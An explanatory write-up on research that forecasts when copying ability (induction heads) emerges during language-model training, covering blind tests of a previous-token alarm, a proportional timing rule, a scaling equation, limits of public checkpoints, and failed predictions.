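For a blind test, Howe fixed the whole rule, recorded it in a public repository, trained new models and scored them once. The rule forecast that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The first test used a wider model and text with less repetition, and the second used a new artificial language of the original type. A later, third test used a revised rule. The last column gives the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on true coverage for each test.

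| What changed | Intervals correct | Median lead | Lowest plausible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model width and amount of repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 74% |
| Language | 9 of 10 | 987.5 steps | 61% |
| Learning rate (revised rule) | 5 of 5 | – | 55% |

None of the three tests produced a false alarm, although the first two had only three negative runs each. Howe had set a pass mark of 7 out of 10 for the first test and had expected the 975-step gap to be the weakest part of the rule.

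The gap stopped giving accurate forecasts when Howe changed the optimization settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of 975 steps would become more than 2,200, so an interval ending 1,125 steps after the alarm would close about 1,000 steps too soon. The first two blind tests succeeded because their changes happened to leave the overall pace of learning much the same.

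Howe found a more stable relationship in 80 earlier runs. The alarm typically came at 0.843 of the time to acquisition, so multiplying the alarm step by about 1.19 gives a forecast of the acquisition step. Because this pattern came from data already collected, Howe ran a third blind test, with the forecast interval fixed beforehand at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used.

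The proportional rule is more robust than the original rule but less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the original rule gives an interval from step 6,325 to 6,625. The proportional rule gives one from 6,105 to 7,480, which is more than four times as wide and not much narrower than the full range of dates in the first 30 runs. In the third test, the actual multipliers were all between 1.16 and 1.23, so a much narrower interval would also have succeeded, but the test did not evaluate one.

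The fraction is also less constant than it looks. It ranged from 0.739 to 0.898 over the 80 runs, so the remaining wait ranged from 10% to 26% of the total, a 2.6-fold difference. For the middle half of the runs, the remaining wait was between 13.5% and 17.5% of the total.

A simple explanation would be that a lower learning rate slows everything down by about the same factor. Any two milestones would then keep roughly the same ratio, whether or not one helped cause the other. Howe considers it an open question why the value is about 0.84, and suggests that different things the model could learn may compete for its gradient updates.

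The order is different in a simplified model of the circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced a two-layer transformer to three adjustable quantities, one for each step of the copying process. They proved that the three always emerge in the same order, with the previous-token step last. Their architecture differs from Howe's, as does their task, in which a model matches labels to items, but the result suggests that a previous-token head might give little or no advance warning in some settings.

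### What the settings predict without a monitor

A developer may be able to estimate the date before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights:

steps to emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size brings induction heads forward by about 23% in steps, and doubling the sequence length by about 35%. Adding model size did not improve the prediction.

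Predicted and observed dates, both measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. The observed count is steps multiplied by B and C, and the predicted count also contains B and C, so the two would correlate strongly across such varied settings even if the equation predicted steps poorly. Cross-validation on steps is a fairer test, and there the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in models left out of the fit.

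The equation gives about step 400 for Pythia's settings. Howe found no sign of induction at step 512, so the estimate is at least 100 steps too early, but it is still useful given that it requires no measurement.

The equation predicts the same date for every seed, so a monitor is useful only if it explains the remaining variation. That variation was modest in both studies. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds each, and the typical variation in date was between about 2% and 16%. In Howe's 30 runs, the earliest and latest dates were each about 13% from the midpoint. The latest date was 1.31 times the earliest, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set for the experiment.

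### Why public checkpoints could not settle it

Howe first looked at the five public Pythia runs that acquired copying at the same checkpoint. At step 512, the previous-token score was already 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019 and the copy advantage was 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the induction score was 0.93 and the copy advantage was 9.7 nats. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) independently reports the same previous-token score at step 512 in two Pythia models, rising to 0.95 by step 1,000.

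The order is therefore right, but these data cannot test a forecast for individual runs. The recorded date for acquiring copying is the same for all five models, even though they might have acquired it nearly 500 steps apart, so we cannot check whether the alarm ranks the runs correctly.

More seeds don't solve this if the checkpoint schedule stays the same. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added the repeated runs that the original suite lacked but kept its checkpoint schedule, which has nothing between steps 512 and 1,000. If copying appears at about step 700 and the alarm comes 16% earlier, the lead is only about 110 steps. Researchers would need checkpoints every few dozen steps to measure that lead well. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports retraining a small Pythia model and saving every 100 steps because the public checkpoints were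 too coarse.

Two other model families at least confirm that the previous-token score rises before copying. In the first OLMo model, the score had reached 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, before copying passed its threshold at 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, when the copy advantage was slightly negative. The next checkpoint in the comparison was at 21 billion, so the gap could be almost any length up to 20 billion tokens.

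A capability can also fade after a model acquires it. In the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. Even a correct forecast of when the capability would first appear would have been a poor guide to the finished model.

### Predictions that failed

Howe reports both failed and successful predictions. Several come from an earlier set of 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition.

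| Expectation | Result |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads form even in text without repetition | They formed in none of 10 runs |
| The previous-token alarm ranks runs better than loss does | The two tied at 0.977 |
| One factor, such as the learning rate, controls the gap | Learning rate and batch size both changed it |
| Some forecaster keeps false alarms to 5% on arithmetic tasks | None did |
| Thresholds fitted to one kind of task work on the other | They failed in both directions |
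| A signal that needs no labelled examples gives 34,200 steps' notice | It raised false alarms on new negative runs |

The last signal performed well on validation runs, with a 34,200-step lead, but not when Howe repeated the test on fresh runs. It was mainly detecting the changes Howe had made to training to shift when grokking occurred, not the approach of grokking itself. Success outside the fitting data therefore did not guarantee that the signal would work on new runs.

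Howe originally dated a capability to when it reached half of that run's highest score. One extreme value late in training can raise the maximum and move the date, which happened twice before Howe switched to absolute thresholds. Howe also tuned one forecaster with a single negative run, which is too few to establish a 5% false alarm rate. Later tests therefore used at least five negative runs for fitting and at least five for testing.

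The grokking runs also showed a trade-off between false alarms and robustness. On digit recognition, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms used the size of the weights as context and gave 10,400 steps' notice on familiar kinds of run. When Howe changed training to hold the weights at a fixed size, it lost most of that notice. A simpler probe of the network's activations still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps' notice, but it was more prone to false alarms. The features that prevent false alarms during ordinary training may be the first to become unreliable when a developer changes the training method.

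### One large run and no negatives

The successful forecasts concern one capability in two-layer models trained on artificial text. Howe does not claim that they carry over to the largest models and names several obstacles. One is that induction heads have a known precursor, while most capabilities that worry developers do not. Before anyone could calibrate an alarm for a model's ability to find security flaws, interpretability researchers would have to discover which circuit produces that ability and what forms before it.

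Another obstacle is that a developer usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no sibling runs from which to estimate the gap or tell whether the date was typical. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs differing only in their seeds can fall into two groups, one generalizing well and the other poorly. A capability that appears suddenly in the next larger model might therefore be due more to a favorable seed than to the model's size.

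Calibrating the rule on small models and applying it to a large one would avoid repeated large runs, but it assumes the same fraction holds at both sizes. The largest size change in Howe's blind tests was from width 256 to 320.

Developers also have no large negative runs. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical thing to transfer from this work, and argues that removing the training signal for a capability could in principle work at any scale. Removing the signal for copying meant generating text without repetition. To do the same for finding security flaws, a developer would have to know which training documents teach the skill and remove them without also removing much of what the model learns about programming.
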